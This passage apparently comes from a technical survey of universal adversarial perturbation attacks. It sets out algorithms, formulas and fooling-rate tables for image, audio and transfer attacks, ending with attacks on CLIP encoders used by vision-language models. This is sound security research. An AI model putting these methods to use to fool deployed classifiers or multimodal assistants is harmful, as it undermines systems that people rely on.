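The shortest step for an image may point against the current v and shorten it. If v has length 10 and the next step has length 3, their sum has length 11.8 when the angle between them is 60 degrees, but only 8.9 when it is 120 degrees. Dai and Shu (2019) argue in *Fast-UAP* that such reversals slow greedy aggregation, because v must grow fairly long before it can fool most images.

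Their algorithm keeps the outer loop and changes the choice of step. The first step is the usual shortest one. After that, among all the steps that would change the image's label, the algorithm picks the one whose direction is closest to that of v:

Δv_i = arg max_r cos(r, v) subject to k(x_i + v + r) ≠ k(x_i)

This can help where greedy aggregation gets stuck. In the earlier example where v is a single number, greedy aggregation alternates between 1 and −1 forever, although 4 would fool the classifier on both inputs. From v = 1, the shortest step for input B is −2, but the step with the same sign as v is +3, which gives v = 4.

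Dai and Shu do not say how they solve the alignment problem, and the formula cannot be the whole method. The step most closely aligned with v is a multiple of v itself, and in a deep network a long enough multiple will change the label of many images. If the algorithm always took that step, v would never change direction. Its entries would grow to the ℓ∞ limit with the same signs as in the first image's perturbation. A perturbation computed for one image is a poor universal perturbation even at full size, so this would not explain the high fooling rates in the experiments. The program presumably limits the length of the step or chooses from a short list. For instance, it could use the steps DeepFool already computes towards the boundary with each rival class, and pick the best-aligned instead of the shortest.

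The experiments used seven ImageNet networks, 10,000 training images, the 50,000 validation images and an ℓ∞ budget of 10. Dai and Shu ran both algorithms until the fooling rate stopped rising. The table gives the white-box fooling rates in per cent.

| Network | Greedy aggregation | Fast-UAP |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 81.53 | 90.67 |
| GoogLeNet | 87.04 | 94.88 |
| VGG-16 | 77.31 | 84.46 |
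| VGG-19 | 76.12 | 80.40 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.41 | 89.58 |
| ResNet-101 | 83.83 | 90.67 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 77.85 | 80.91 |

The average gain is 6.64 points. The 9% gain in the abstract also includes tests on networks other than the one used to compute v. The baseline seems fair. Its rates for VGG-16 and VGG-19 are within two points of the 2016 rates, and its rate for GoogLeNet is eight points higher, probably because the original algorithm stopped once it reached its target.

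Fast-UAP was also faster, reaching a 60% fooling rate on DenseNet-121 in about 1,500 seconds, compared with about 5,100 seconds for greedy aggregation. On ResNet-50, it reached 60% with about 2,500 images instead of 6,500. This suggests that the aligned steps take little more computation than DeepFool's, or that Fast-UAP needs far fewer of them.

Dai and Shu leave open why alignment raises the final fooling rate as well as the speed. Alignment may make fuller use of the budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 10, a perturbation reaches an ℓ2 length of about 3,900 only if every entry is at its limit, and steps that partly cancel leave many entries well below it. Enlarging the greedy vector until it filled the same budget would show how much of the gain comes from length alone. Steps in the direction of v may also undo less of the progress on earlier images, since v is largely the sum of the steps that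 fooled them.

Because alignment favours agreement with v, it will also tend to keep v in a poor direction if the first few images send it there. The consistent gains suggest that this is not a serious problem on ImageNet, where many different directions work.

### Crossing several boundaries with one step

Image-recognition services often return several labels, so an attack that only swaps the two most likely classes leaves the correct label on the list. *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) also changes the inner step, extending DeepFool to push the original class out of the top k predictions.

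Their method, kFool, linearises the boundaries with k rival classes. It adds up the unit vectors that point straight towards these boundaries to get a direction u, and adds up the distances to get a total D. The step is

r = D u / ‖u‖²

and kFool repeats it until the original class has left the top k. For example, let an image be at distance 1 from two flat boundaries, in the directions (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). Then u is (0.4, 0.8), D is 2, and the step is (1, 2), which reaches both boundaries at once. DeepFool's step towards the first boundary, (1, 0), would increase the distance to the second from 1 to 1.6.

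Tursynbek and colleagues then replaced DeepFool with kFool in the greedy loop. They computed v on 10,000 ImageNet validation images with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 and tested it on the other 40,000. With k = 3, the share of images whose original class left the top three rose from 68.8% to 73.2% on VGG-16, from 80.3% to 85.5% on MobileNetV2 and from 66.0% to 67.2% on ResNet-18.

The ordinary fooling rate also rose, from 79.1% to 82.3% on VGG-16 and from 88.5% to 91.5% on MobileNetV2, but by only 0.6 points on ResNet-18. These gains are surprising because the new steps solved a harder problem than the fooling rate requires, which seemed likely to waste part of the budget.

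The gain may arise because the original steps left too little margin. Pushing a class out of the top three leaves it well behind the winner, so a later step is less likely to restore it. For k = 5, kFool's perturbations on ImageNet were about 2.5 times as long as DeepFool's in the ℓ2 norm, so kFool may act much like DeepFool with a large overshoot. Alternatively, a sum of several normals may depend less on the particular image than a single normal does. Running DeepFool with steps as long as kFool's would distinguish between the two explanations.

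The same reasoning extends to other kinds of classifier. A multi-label classifier makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each label, so an image has one boundary per label, and the attacker may want to cross some boundaries but not others. Each such requirement adds an inequality to the system. With a graph classifier, if the attacker can only add or remove whole connections, rounding becomes a problem. A boundary step might change a connection by 0.3, and rounding this to zero or one could destroy the step's effect, much as clipping does with images.

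### Other attacks inside the loop

DeepFool cannot push an image toward a chosen class. Replacing it with a targeted attack makes greedy aggregation targeted too, and the loop then processes every image that the perturbation v has not yet moved into the target class.

Hirano and Takemoto (2019), in *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, used a targeted version of the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of fixed length in the direction that lowers the loss for the target class. With an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself:

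r = −ε ∇L(x + v, y) / ‖∇L(x + v, y)‖₂

Here y is the target class and ε is the length of the step. Unlike DeepFool, this method often falls short of the boundary. The algorithm therefore adds the step only if it moves the image into the target class.

On ImageNet, each step was limited to ε = 0.5, while the budgets were 3,000 and 4,000, so v needed at least 6,000 successful steps to reach the smaller budget. An image contributes a step only when adding v puts it within 0.5 of the target region. The first steps must therefore come from images that are already close to the target class, and more images come within reach as v grows. This selection may help the attack, because images whose steps would oppose v rarely get close enough to affect it.

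Hirano and Takemoto tried three target classes on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, using 40,000 ImageNet validation images to compute v and the other 10,000 to test it. The table shows the percentage of test images that v moved into the target class.

| Target class | Network | ξ = 3,000 | ξ = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | VGG-16 | 57.6 | 80.6 |
| Golf ball | VGG-19 | 55.2 | 80.1 |
| Golf ball | ResNet-50 | 66.5 | 89.8 |
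| Broccoli | VGG-16 | 29.0 | 59.5 |
| Broccoli | VGG-19 | 30.5 | 59.4 |
| Broccoli | ResNet-50 | 46.6 | 73.9 |
| Stone wall | VGG-16 | 46.7 | 74.5 |
| Stone wall | VGG-19 | 48.1 | 72.9 |
| Stone wall | ResNet-50 | 74.4 | 91.3 |

Random vectors of the same size succeeded on less than 1% of images. The ℓ2 limits were 1.5 and 2 times the usual 2000, so the success rates are hard to compare with those of untargeted attacks. Still, the results show that the greedy loop can produce targeted universal perturbations without DeepFool or any other search for the nearest boundary.

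*On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Michels, Uelwer and colleagues, 2019) updates v using a batch of images instead of one image at a time. It takes images that the network still classifies correctly, computes a fast gradient sign step for each, and adds the average of these steps to v. Where the steps disagree, they cancel in the average, so only what they have in common is added to v.

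Michels and colleagues did not limit the perturbation's norm and stopped when accuracy fell below 50%. They tested ordinary convolutional networks and capsule networks, which group neurons into vectors, on four datasets of small images. The resulting universal perturbations were visible to people and about 6 to 17 times as long as DeepFool's average perturbation for a single image. They did not compare their method with the original loop, so the experiment shows that averaging produces a v that works, but not whether that v is better.

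### Greedy aggregation for sound

Abdoli and colleagues applied the greedy loop to networks that classify sound. They replaced DeepFool with DDN, a minimum-norm attack that usually finds shorter perturbations. DDN can also target a chosen class, so one program could produce both untargeted and targeted universal perturbations.

The main tests used recordings of city sounds in ten classes, such as sirens, drilling and dog barks. Each clip consisted of 50,999 numbers. For each of five networks, Abdoli and colleagues computed v on 1,000 clips and stopped when it fooled the network on 90% of them. They then tested it on 874 other clips.

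Even with DDN's more precise steps, v can generalize poorly to new clips. For 1D CNN Rand, one of the five networks, the untargeted v fooled 91% of the clips used to compute it but only 41% of the test clips. In the ImageNet experiments of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, the corresponding gap was never more than 2.4 points. The sample here was ten times smaller, which may explain part of the difference, but the gap for SincNet was only about 3 points.

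### Replacing the loop with a penalty

Their alternative, the penalty method, drops the separate steps and searches for v directly. It minimises the loudness of v plus a hinge term for each clip x_i in a batch:

SPL(v) + c·G_i(v)

G_i(v) = max( f_y(x_i + v) − max_{j≠y} f_j(x_i + v), −κ )

SPL is the sound pressure level in decibels, y is the clip's correct class, and f_j is the network's score for class j. The first expression inside G_i is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. G_i falls as v reduces this lead, then stays constant once another class is κ points ahead. The constant c sets the balance between keeping v quiet and fooling the network.

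The hinge term addresses several of the faults. With κ above zero, a clip that v only just fools still adds to the loss, so the method builds up a margin. The method also sums the gradients over a whole batch before it changes v, so each update balances gains on some clips against setbacks on others. Like a minimum-norm attack, it tries to keep the perturbation small, but it minimizes the norm of the shared vector instead of the norm of each step.

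Minimising a sum of hinge terms does not solve the selection problem, because the sum is not a count of fooled inputs. In the earlier example with two inputs and a budget of 2, minimising the total shortfall gives a vector that narrowly fails to fool either input, although other vectors within the budget fool one. The penalty method avoids this outcome only because it has no fixed budget and can make v longer.

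The table compares the two methods for untargeted attacks on city sounds. A higher signal-to-noise ratio means that v is quieter relative to the clip. An increase of 6 decibels halves the amplitude of v relative to the clip.

| Network | Greedy, test clips fooled | Penalty, test clips fooled | Greedy, signal-to-noise ratio | Penalty, signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D CNN Rand | 41.2% | 87.6% | 25.2 dB | 20.4 dB |
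| 1D CNN Gamma | 73.7% | 85.8% | 22.9 dB | 20.6 dB |
| ENVnet-V2 | 66.9% | 83.1% | 25.0 dB | 18.7 dB |
| SincNet | 88.6% | 91.9% | 24.0 dB | 30.0 dB |
| SincNet+VGG19 | 83.8% | 86.5% | 26.4 dB | 23.6 dB |

The penalty method fooled more clips on every network, but on four of the five its perturbations were also louder, with twice the amplitude on ENVnet-V2. The clearest evidence for the method comes from SincNet, where its perturbation was both quieter and more successful. In the targeted tests, its perturbations were quieter and more successful on both SincNet and SincNet+VGG19. On the other three networks they were again more successful but up to 2 decibels louder.

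The two methods performed more similarly in a larger test on spoken commands. Abdoli and colleagues attacked the winning entry in a public speech-recognition contest, computing v on 3,000 clips and testing it on more than 158,000. The penalty method fooled the model on 87.5% of clips and greedy aggregation on 83.4%. For targeted attacks, greedy aggregation was slightly ahead, at 85.5% to 85.0%.

The penalty method's advantage is clearest when the attacker has few clips. Greedy aggregation stops once it has fooled every clip in the sample, regardless of how well v works on others. With a single clip, it would stop after one DDN step, and v would just be that clip's own perturbation. The penalty method can keep increasing the margin on the same clip.

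To test this, Abdoli and colleagues raised κ to 90 and computed v from one random clip of each class in turn. These perturbations fooled 1D CNN Gamma on an average of 69.8% of the test clips, ranging from 56.1% to 79.6%. Targeted perturbations from a single clip succeeded on 60.2%. The untargeted perturbations were fairly loud, with a signal-to-noise ratio averaging 18.5 decibels, somewhat below the 20 that Abdoli and colleagues consider acceptable. Some of the success therefore comes from size, but a method that stopped at the boundary could not have used a larger size.

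### What the convergence proof assumes

Abdoli and colleagues also present a proof that the penalty method converges to the quietest perturbation that fools every clip. They acknowledge that the theorem is for convex optimisation and neural networks are not convex, and that it assumes κ = 0. Their experiments used κ from 10 to 90, which allows G_i to be negative, and the inequalities in the proof then no longer hold.

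The proof also assumes that each iteration finds the exact minimum of the objective, but the algorithm takes only one gradient step on a batch of clips. It also assumes that v ends up fooling every clip, which is the main thing an attacker would want it to prove. Standard penalty methods address this by increasing c over time to penalize violations more heavily, but here c stays fixed at 0.2 or 0.15.

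With a fixed c, minimizing the objective exactly would be useless because it would shrink v to zero, leaving no perturbation. Loudness in decibels falls without limit as v approaches zero, while the hinge term stays finite. The algorithm can succeed in practice because it moves in small steps and stops once v fools 90% of the sample, without reaching that minimum.

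## Is it better to maximise the loss over many inputs at once?

For an attacker with a fixed norm budget, it usually is. In 2018, Shafahi and colleagues gave up looking for boundaries and searched directly for the vector that makes the network perform worst on average:

maximise (1/N) Σ_i L(x_i + v, y_i) subject to ‖v‖_p ≤ ξ

Here L is normally the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to class y_i. The loss is 0.01 when p is 0.99, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The budget limits the size of v, so this attack doesn't need the extra term that the penalty method for audio uses to keep v small.

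### The algorithm

The procedure is much like ordinary network training, except that it changes v instead of the weights and raises the loss instead of lowering it:

1. Start with v = 0 or a small random vector.
2. Take a batch of images, for example 128, and add v to each.
3. Compute the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to v.
4. Move v a short way in the direction that raises the loss. With an ℓ∞ budget, this usually means changing every entry by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient.
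5. Project v back into the budget and go on to the next batch.

Each image needs only one forward and one backward pass per visit, and a graphics processor can process the whole batch in parallel, whereas greedy aggregation has to process the images one at a time.

The rule for step 4 strongly affects how far accuracy falls. Shafahi and colleagues tried four rules on a CIFAR-10 network with 95.2% accuracy, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8. Steps proportional to the raw gradient lowered accuracy to 42.6%, steps using only the gradient's sign lowered it to 13.8%, and momentum and Adam each lowered it to about 13%.

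Shafahi and colleagues point out that stochastic gradient methods have convergence guarantees if the steps shrink over time. For a deep network, these guarantees are about reaching points where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best v. The ImageNet experiments also kept the step size fixed at 1 rather than shrinking it. The theory is therefore not a strong reason to prefer this attack to greedy aggregation.

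### What each image contributes

The two attacks have more in common than their descriptions suggest. For one image, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss works out as

∇L = Σ_{k≠y} p_k w′_k

where p_k is the probability of class k and w′_k = ∇f_k − ∇f_y is the gradient difference that DeepFool uses. DeepFool picks the class with the nearest linearised boundary and moves along its w′_k. The loss gradient mixes the w′_k of all rival classes, giving more weight to the likelier ones.

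DeepFool and cross-entropy differ most in how much each image changes v. DeepFool gives the most weight to images that are furthest from being fooled, while cross-entropy gives the most weight to those that v has already fooled or nearly fooled. Suppose there are two classes, w′ has length 2, and the original class leads by 4 points. DeepFool takes a step of length 4/2 = 2, but the loss gradient has a length of only 0.04 because the rival class's probability is 1.8%. If v has already fooled the image and the rival leads by 4 points, DeepFool's step is zero and the gradient's length is 1.96.

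The gradient of cross-entropy depends on the network's confidence and can almost vanish, which can be a drawback. Li, Yang and colleagues objected to cross-entropy partly for this reason in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example* (2022). But a universal attack doesn't have to fool every image, and neglecting those that are hard to fool can help.

In the earlier example with two inputs and an ℓ2 budget of 2, greedy aggregation narrowly failed on both inputs. If each score gap equals the distance to the boundary, the average cross-entropy is highest at about v = (1.98, 0.31), which fools input 1 but not input 2. An equally good vector fools only input 2. Perfectly balanced steps from zero would still lead to a compromise that fools neither, but random batches are rarely that balanced.

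### Why the loss is capped

Maximising the average loss can give too much weight to a single image. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the perturbation v can raise the average by making the network extremely wrong about that image.

Suppose one vector raises the loss to 100 on one of ten images and leaves it at 0.1 on the other nine, for an average of 10.1. A second vector raises the loss to 3 on all ten, so the network gives each original class a probability of only 5%. The second is clearly the better universal perturbation, but its average loss is lower.

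Shafahi and colleagues therefore replace the loss with min(L, β). With β = 9, the averages become 1.0 and 3, so the second vector now has the higher average. A loss of 9 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 8,000. When an image's loss exceeds 9, the capped loss is constant, so its gradient is zero and the image doesn't affect the update to v until its loss falls below 9 again. The attack was more successful on Inception-V3, an ImageNet network, with this cap than without one.

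### The head-to-head test

Shafahi and colleagues ran both attacks on the same 5,000 ImageNet training images for ten passes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10. For greedy aggregation, they used the original code and its suggested settings. The table gives the networks' accuracy and the time each attack took.

| | InceptionV1 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, validation images | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Greedy aggregation, training images | 43.5% | 39.5% |
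| Greedy aggregation, validation images | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Loss maximisation, training images | 17.2% | 23.1% |
| Loss maximisation, validation images | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Greedy aggregation, time | 9,856 s | 6,076 s |
| Loss maximisation, time | 482 s | 953 s |

Loss maximisation left about half as many correct predictions on InceptionV1 as greedy aggregation did, and took a twentieth of the time. On VGG16 it was about six times as fast. It also lowered accuracy further on smaller images. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 20.0% with greedy aggregation and to 13.9% with loss maximisation. On MNIST, with a budget of 76.5, or 30% of the full brightness range, it fell from 99.3% to 24.9% with greedy aggregation and to 5.7% with loss maximisation.

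The test favoured greedy aggregation in one respect, since it had the same number of passes and far more computing time. But part of the speed difference arose because DeepFool ran on single images while the other attack used batches, so the times reflect the implementations as well as the methods.

Measuring success by accuracy may also have helped loss maximisation, because greedy aggregation also searches for a perturbation that changes the labels of the roughly 30% of images that the network already gets wrong.

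A larger concern is that greedy aggregation did much worse here than in 2016. On InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached a fooling rate of 78.9% with the same budget, which means only 21.1% of images kept their label. Accuracy could be 40.7% at that rate only if v corrected nearly two thirds of the network's original mistakes, which is hardly credible. The smaller sample used here may explain some of the shortfall, since the 2016 perturbations came from 10,000 images.

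### Repeating the comparison

*Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) and *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reran both attacks with 10,000 training images and measured the fooling rate. The table lists their white-box results, in per cent, beside the rates from 2016. The first 2016 figure is for CaffeNet instead of AlexNet.

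| Network | Greedy, 2016 | Greedy, 2023 rerun | Greedy, 2025 rerun | Loss, 2023 | Loss, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 93.3 | 86.5 | 84.3 | 96.0 | 96.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9 | 74.5 | 55.0 | 90.7 | 86.1 |
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 76.7 | 75.4 | 93.5 | 92.8 |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 74.8 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0 | 79.4 | 57.4 | 90.8 | 90.3 |

Loss maximisation beats even the best greedy result in the table on every network. The size of its lead is much less certain, because the greedy results for GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 vary by more than 20 points. Dai and Shu, who ran greedy aggregation until it stopped improving, got 87.0% on GoogLeNet, within four points of the best loss-maximisation result, but 77.3% on VGG-16, about 16 points behind. The advantage on the VGG networks is therefore solid, but much of the advantage on GoogLeNet may come from weak reruns of the greedy method.

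Both attacks do worse with only 500 training images. In the 2025 rerun, greedy aggregation averaged 27% over the five networks and loss maximisation averaged 60%. On ResNet-152 the two were almost equally poor, at 18% and 19%.

### An attack on the hidden layers

A third approach, which uses neither boundaries nor the loss, is to look for the vector that most disturbs one of the network's hidden layers. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) did this in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, expecting the disturbance to change the label.

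Let h(x) be the output of the chosen layer. For a small v, the change in this output is approximately J(x)v, where the Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of every output of the layer with respect to every pixel value. The attack solves

maximise Σ_j ‖J(x_j)v‖_q^q subject to ‖v‖_p = ξ

over a batch of images. The solution is called a (p, q)-singular vector, and with p = q = 2 it is the ordinary first singular vector of all the Jacobians stacked on top of each other. Khrulkov and Oseledets mostly used p = ∞, to suit an ℓ∞ budget, and q = 10, which gives most weight to the units that change most.

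For 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19, the stacked matrix J would take about 30 terabytes to store. The attack avoids storing it by using the power method, which needs only the products of J and its transpose with vectors. Each round multiplies v by J to estimate how every unit would change, raises the size of each change to the power q − 1 while keeping its sign, and multiplies the result by the transpose of J to get back to pixels. With p = ∞, the new v is the sign of each entry of this product, scaled to the budget.

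This places the attack between the other two. Like DeepFool, it replaces the network with a linear approximation. But it solves a single fixed-budget problem for all images together. Each round of the power method amounts to computing a gradient and taking its sign, much as in loss maximisation. If the attack uses only one image and replaces the hidden layer with the loss, it reduces to the fast gradient sign method.

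The method works with very few images. A vector computed from 64 images fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the 50,000 validation images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet50 on 44%. With 16 images, the rate on VGG-19 was still 56%. Khrulkov and Oseledets estimated that 32 images and one minute of computing would give a fooling rate of about 60%. On the same hardware, greedy aggregation took about ten minutes with 128 images and reached only about 20%.

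However, the singular-vector attack levelled off at about 63%, while greedy aggregation kept improving as it received more images. One likely reason is that the attack computes its Jacobians at the original images and never updates them as v grows, although a perturbation of size 10 is large enough to change the network's behaviour. Its objective also doesn't use the labels. Since ‖Jv‖ is the same for v and −v, the objective gives no basis for choosing the one more likely to push images across a boundary.

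A large disturbance in a hidden layer doesn't guarantee a high fooling rate either. In VGG-19, the layer that gave the highest fooling rate had a singular value of 785, while a later layer with a value of 3,064 gave a rate of only 52%. The approach is still useful when data are scarce or v may change only a few pixels. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) reports fooling rates above 50% using 256 images and changing 5% of the pixels.

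### Which loss works best?

Attackers can use losses other than cross-entropy. Weng and colleagues compared six losses under the same conditions: 20,000 training images, five passes, batches of 20, the Adam optimiser and an ℓ∞ budget of 10. For each loss, they computed v once from ImageNet and once from COCO, a different collection of everyday photographs, and tested both versions on ImageNet. The table gives the average white-box fooling rate, in per cent, on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50.

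| Loss | What the attack tries to do | ImageNet | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Make the class scores with and without v dissimilar | 96.1 | 95.6 |
| Cross-entropy | Lower the probability of the original class | 94.2 | 93.3 |
| Relative cross-entropy | Do the same using only the change in the scores | 94.2 | 94.0 |
| Feature | Raise the activity of the hidden layers | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Margin | Put another class ahead of the original one | 88.3 | 77.5 |
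| Least likely class | Make the lowest-scoring class win | 87.9 | 85.4 |

The cosine loss is the cosine of the angle between the score vectors for x and x + v, which the attacker minimises. It needs no labels, and because it stays between −1 and 1, no single image can dominate the average and the attacker doesn't need a cap. It also suits the way universal perturbations work. *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* (2021) found that the average scores of perturbed images are roughly proportional to the network's scores for v alone, and that the fooling rate rises as v comes to dominate the scores.

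The margin loss is the closest to DeepFool. It is essentially the hinge term from the penalty method for sound. It measures how far the original class's score exceeds the highest score among the other classes, and the attack reduces this gap until another class's score is higher by a set amount. DeepFool divides the same kind of score gap by the length of w′_k to get a distance, so the margin loss is an unscaled distance to the decision boundary.

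Leaving out the division changes which boundary the attack targets. In the earlier dog example, the margin loss would first push the image towards "wolf", which has the closer score, rather than "sofa", which has the closer boundary.

Weng and colleagues write that the margin loss is consistently more successful in both targeted and untargeted attacks. Their own results contradict this for untargeted vectors, where the margin loss came fifth on ImageNet and last on COCO. It reached 97.9% when they trained a second network to generate the perturbations, but that network produced a different perturbation for each image, so the result doesn't describe a single universal vector. For targeted attacks with a single vector, the margin loss was slightly ahead of cross-entropy, at 78.1% against 76.6%.

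The poor untargeted result may come from a known weakness of hinge terms, which can favour compromises that leave many images just short of their boundaries. The settings also matter, because Zhang and colleagues reached 94.3% on VGG-16 with a margin loss in 2020, compared with 88.8% in this test.

Aiming at a nearby boundary still seems to help. The cross-entropy attack that pushed images towards their least likely class was 6 to 8 points less effective than the one that only pushed them away from their original class. Weng and colleagues attribute this to the boundary with the least likely class being farther away.

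### Steadier gradients

Most newer attacks keep the basic loop of loss maximisation but change the gradients that go into it. Liu and colleagues focused on the step that takes the gradient's sign. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is −0.01 on one batch and 1.00 on the next. The sum is 0.99, so the attack should raise the pixel. But if it takes the sign after each batch, it lowers the pixel by one step and then raises it by one step, which leaves the pixel unchanged.

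Larger batches make such reversals rarer, but Liu and colleagues found that very large ones produced vectors that worked less well on new images. Their attack, stochastic gradient aggregation, takes a series of trial steps on small batches and records the raw gradient at each. It then goes back to the original v, adds up the recorded gradients and takes a single sign step. When they kept the trial steps instead, with the same number of gradient computations, the results were much worse, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

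### Harder training images

Li and colleagues reintroduced per-input attacks, but used them to lower the loss rather than raise it. Before each update of v, their method gives every training image its own small perturbation, which makes the network more confident in the image's class. It then updates v to raise the loss on these images, which are now harder to attack.

They argue that per-input perturbations destroy fragile features, so v has to rely on sturdier ones that work on many images. Another explanation is that the first stage usually moves images away from their boundaries, so a vector that still fools them will fool the originals with some margin. The lack of such a margin was one of the main weaknesses of DeepFool's steps. The per-input stage uses a gradient method with momentum instead of DeepFool because it doesn't need to find a boundary.

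DM-UAP, the attack proposed in the 2025 paper, also adjusts the network. For each batch, it first changes the network's weights slightly to lower the loss, then changes the images to lower it further, and finally updates v using the changed weights and images. The next batch starts from the original weights. The permitted changes grow from one pass to the next, because training v works poorly if the task is too hard at the start.

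The table shows the average white-box fooling rates from that paper's tests on AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, and the time needed to compute v for VGG-16.

| Attack | 10,000 images | 500 images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy aggregation | 69.4% | 27.1% | not reported |
| Plain loss maximisation | 91.7% | 60.4% | 28 min |
| Li and colleagues | 94.7% | 86.6% | 73 min |
| Liu and colleagues | 94.5% | 77.9% | 89 min |
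| DM-UAP | 95.9% | 92.3% | 141 min |

With 10,000 images, fooling rates have little room to improve. DM-UAP fools VGG-16 on 98.4% of validation images, and its lowest rate is 92.9%, on ResNet-152. Liu and colleagues report an average of 95.93% for their own attack with momentum added, almost the same as DM-UAP's 95.92%. The differences are much larger with 500 images, where DM-UAP does about as well as plain loss maximisation does with 10,000. An attacker with plenty of images can save most of the computing time by using plain loss maximisation, and the fooling rate drops by only a few percentage points.

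### Work from 2026

Some programs clip v itself to keep x + v within the valid pixel range for the current image, then carry the clipped v over to the next image. This prevents v from being negative where the current image is black or positive where it is white. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Stochastic Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Fixed Optimization Constraint* that if such a procedure converges, the resulting v keeps x + v valid for every training image. If every pixel is black in one training image and white in another, v must be zero.

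Jin and colleagues fix the limits in advance by averaging them over the images. If a pixel is black in half the images and mid-grey in the rest, a budget of 10 allows changes from 0 to 10 where it is black and from −10 to 10 where it is grey, so the averaged limits are −5 and 10. Their attack also adds random noise to its gradient steps. They apply their criticism to greedy aggregation and to the attack of Shafahi and colleagues, but both algorithms, as published, project v only onto the norm budget. The criticism holds for programs that store the clipped vector, and an attacker can avoid the problem by clipping only the final image.

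*Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) replaces gradient ascent with an evolutionary search over 64 generations. It lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy by 29.2%, far less than the fall from 69.7% to 19.8% that Shafahi and colleagues achieved. Its perturbation was also smaller, with a mean squared pixel change below 50, compared with 100 for one that changes every pixel by the full ℓ∞ budget of 10.

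None of these newer attacks uses boundary steps. Yet Fast-UAP, Dai and Shu's version of greedy aggregation with aligned boundary steps, has one of the highest published fooling rates for GoogLeNet, 94.9%, compared with 93.3% for DM-UAP. On VGG-16, Fast-UAP is 14 percentage points behind DM-UAP. Nobody has tested the two under the same conditions.

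## Do universal perturbations work on current models and on models the attacker cannot inspect?

Universal perturbations often work in both cases, though usually with lower success rates than in white-box tests. An attacker who cannot read a model's weights can compute a perturbation on a different model, which may transfer to the target, or query the target and build the perturbation from its outputs.

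### Transfer between image networks

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each of the six vectors they had computed by greedy aggregation, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10, on the other five networks. The table gives the fooling rates in per cent.

| v computed on | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 55.8 (CaffeNet) | 73.1 (VGG-19) | 62.4 |
| VGG-19 | 53.6 (GoogLeNet) | 73.5 (VGG-16) | 61.3 |
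| VGG-F | 42.1 (VGG-16, VGG-19) | 71.8 (CaffeNet) | 50.4 |
| CaffeNet | 39.9 (VGG-16, VGG-19) | 74.0 (VGG-F) | 49.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 45.5 (VGG-19) | 50.5 (GoogLeNet) | 47.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2 (VGG-16) | 46.2 (VGG-F) | 42.9 |

All the rates above 70% are between networks with similar designs. Transfer between two networks also depends on the direction. The vector from VGG-19 fooled GoogLeNet on 53.6% of images, but the one from GoogLeNet fooled VGG-19 on 39.8%. Random vectors about half as long changed about 10% of CaffeNet's labels, so noise alone is unlikely to explain rates of 40% or more.

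All six are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Many newer models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, from January 2026, tested a vector computed on GoogLeNet against the transformer ViT-B/16, and accuracy fell from 81.1% to 58.2%. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, it fell from 76.1% to 30.9%.

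This evolutionary search uses only the network's outputs, without boundary steps or gradients, so it would also work on a black-box model, though it would need about 200,000 queries. It keeps 50 candidate vectors and scores each by how many images in a batch of 64 the network misclassifies, with a penalty for vectors that are too large. It then mixes pairs of high-scoring candidates entry by entry, replaces a few entries with random values and sets some others to zero. The size limit tightens over the 64 generations, and the search switches to a new batch every four generations so that v does not overfit one set of images.

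The search may not have caused much of the damage. The vector hurt ResNet-50 more than GoogLeNet, the network it was meant for. In the example images from the run, the misclassification rate was 52% in the first generation, when the candidates were random, and 55% at the end. The search mainly made the noise smaller while keeping its effect. A test with random noise as large as the final vector would show how much of the drop on ViT-B/16 is specific to this vector.

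### Image-text models

CLIP trains a pair of networks on images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for text. Training brings the embeddings of matching images and captions close together. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, use a CLIP image network, called an encoder, to process the picture.

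DeepFool does not fit such an encoder well, because the encoder has no fixed classes. Decision boundaries appear only when a user supplies a list of labels, and they move when the list changes. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, therefore attack the embedding itself. Their vector v makes the embedding of the perturbed image as unlike the original as possible:

minimise E_x[ sim( f(x + v), f(x) ) ] subject to ‖v‖_∞ ≤ 12/255

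Here f is the image encoder, sim measures similarity, and v is a small change to the whole image. The attack follows the sign of the loss gradient and limits v to 12/255, compared with the usual 10/255.

To make v transfer, Huang and colleagues average this loss over several encoders from a pool of 16, 32 or 64. Computing gradients for the whole pool at every step would be slow, so they use a quarter of it each time, choosing the encoders with the highest values of

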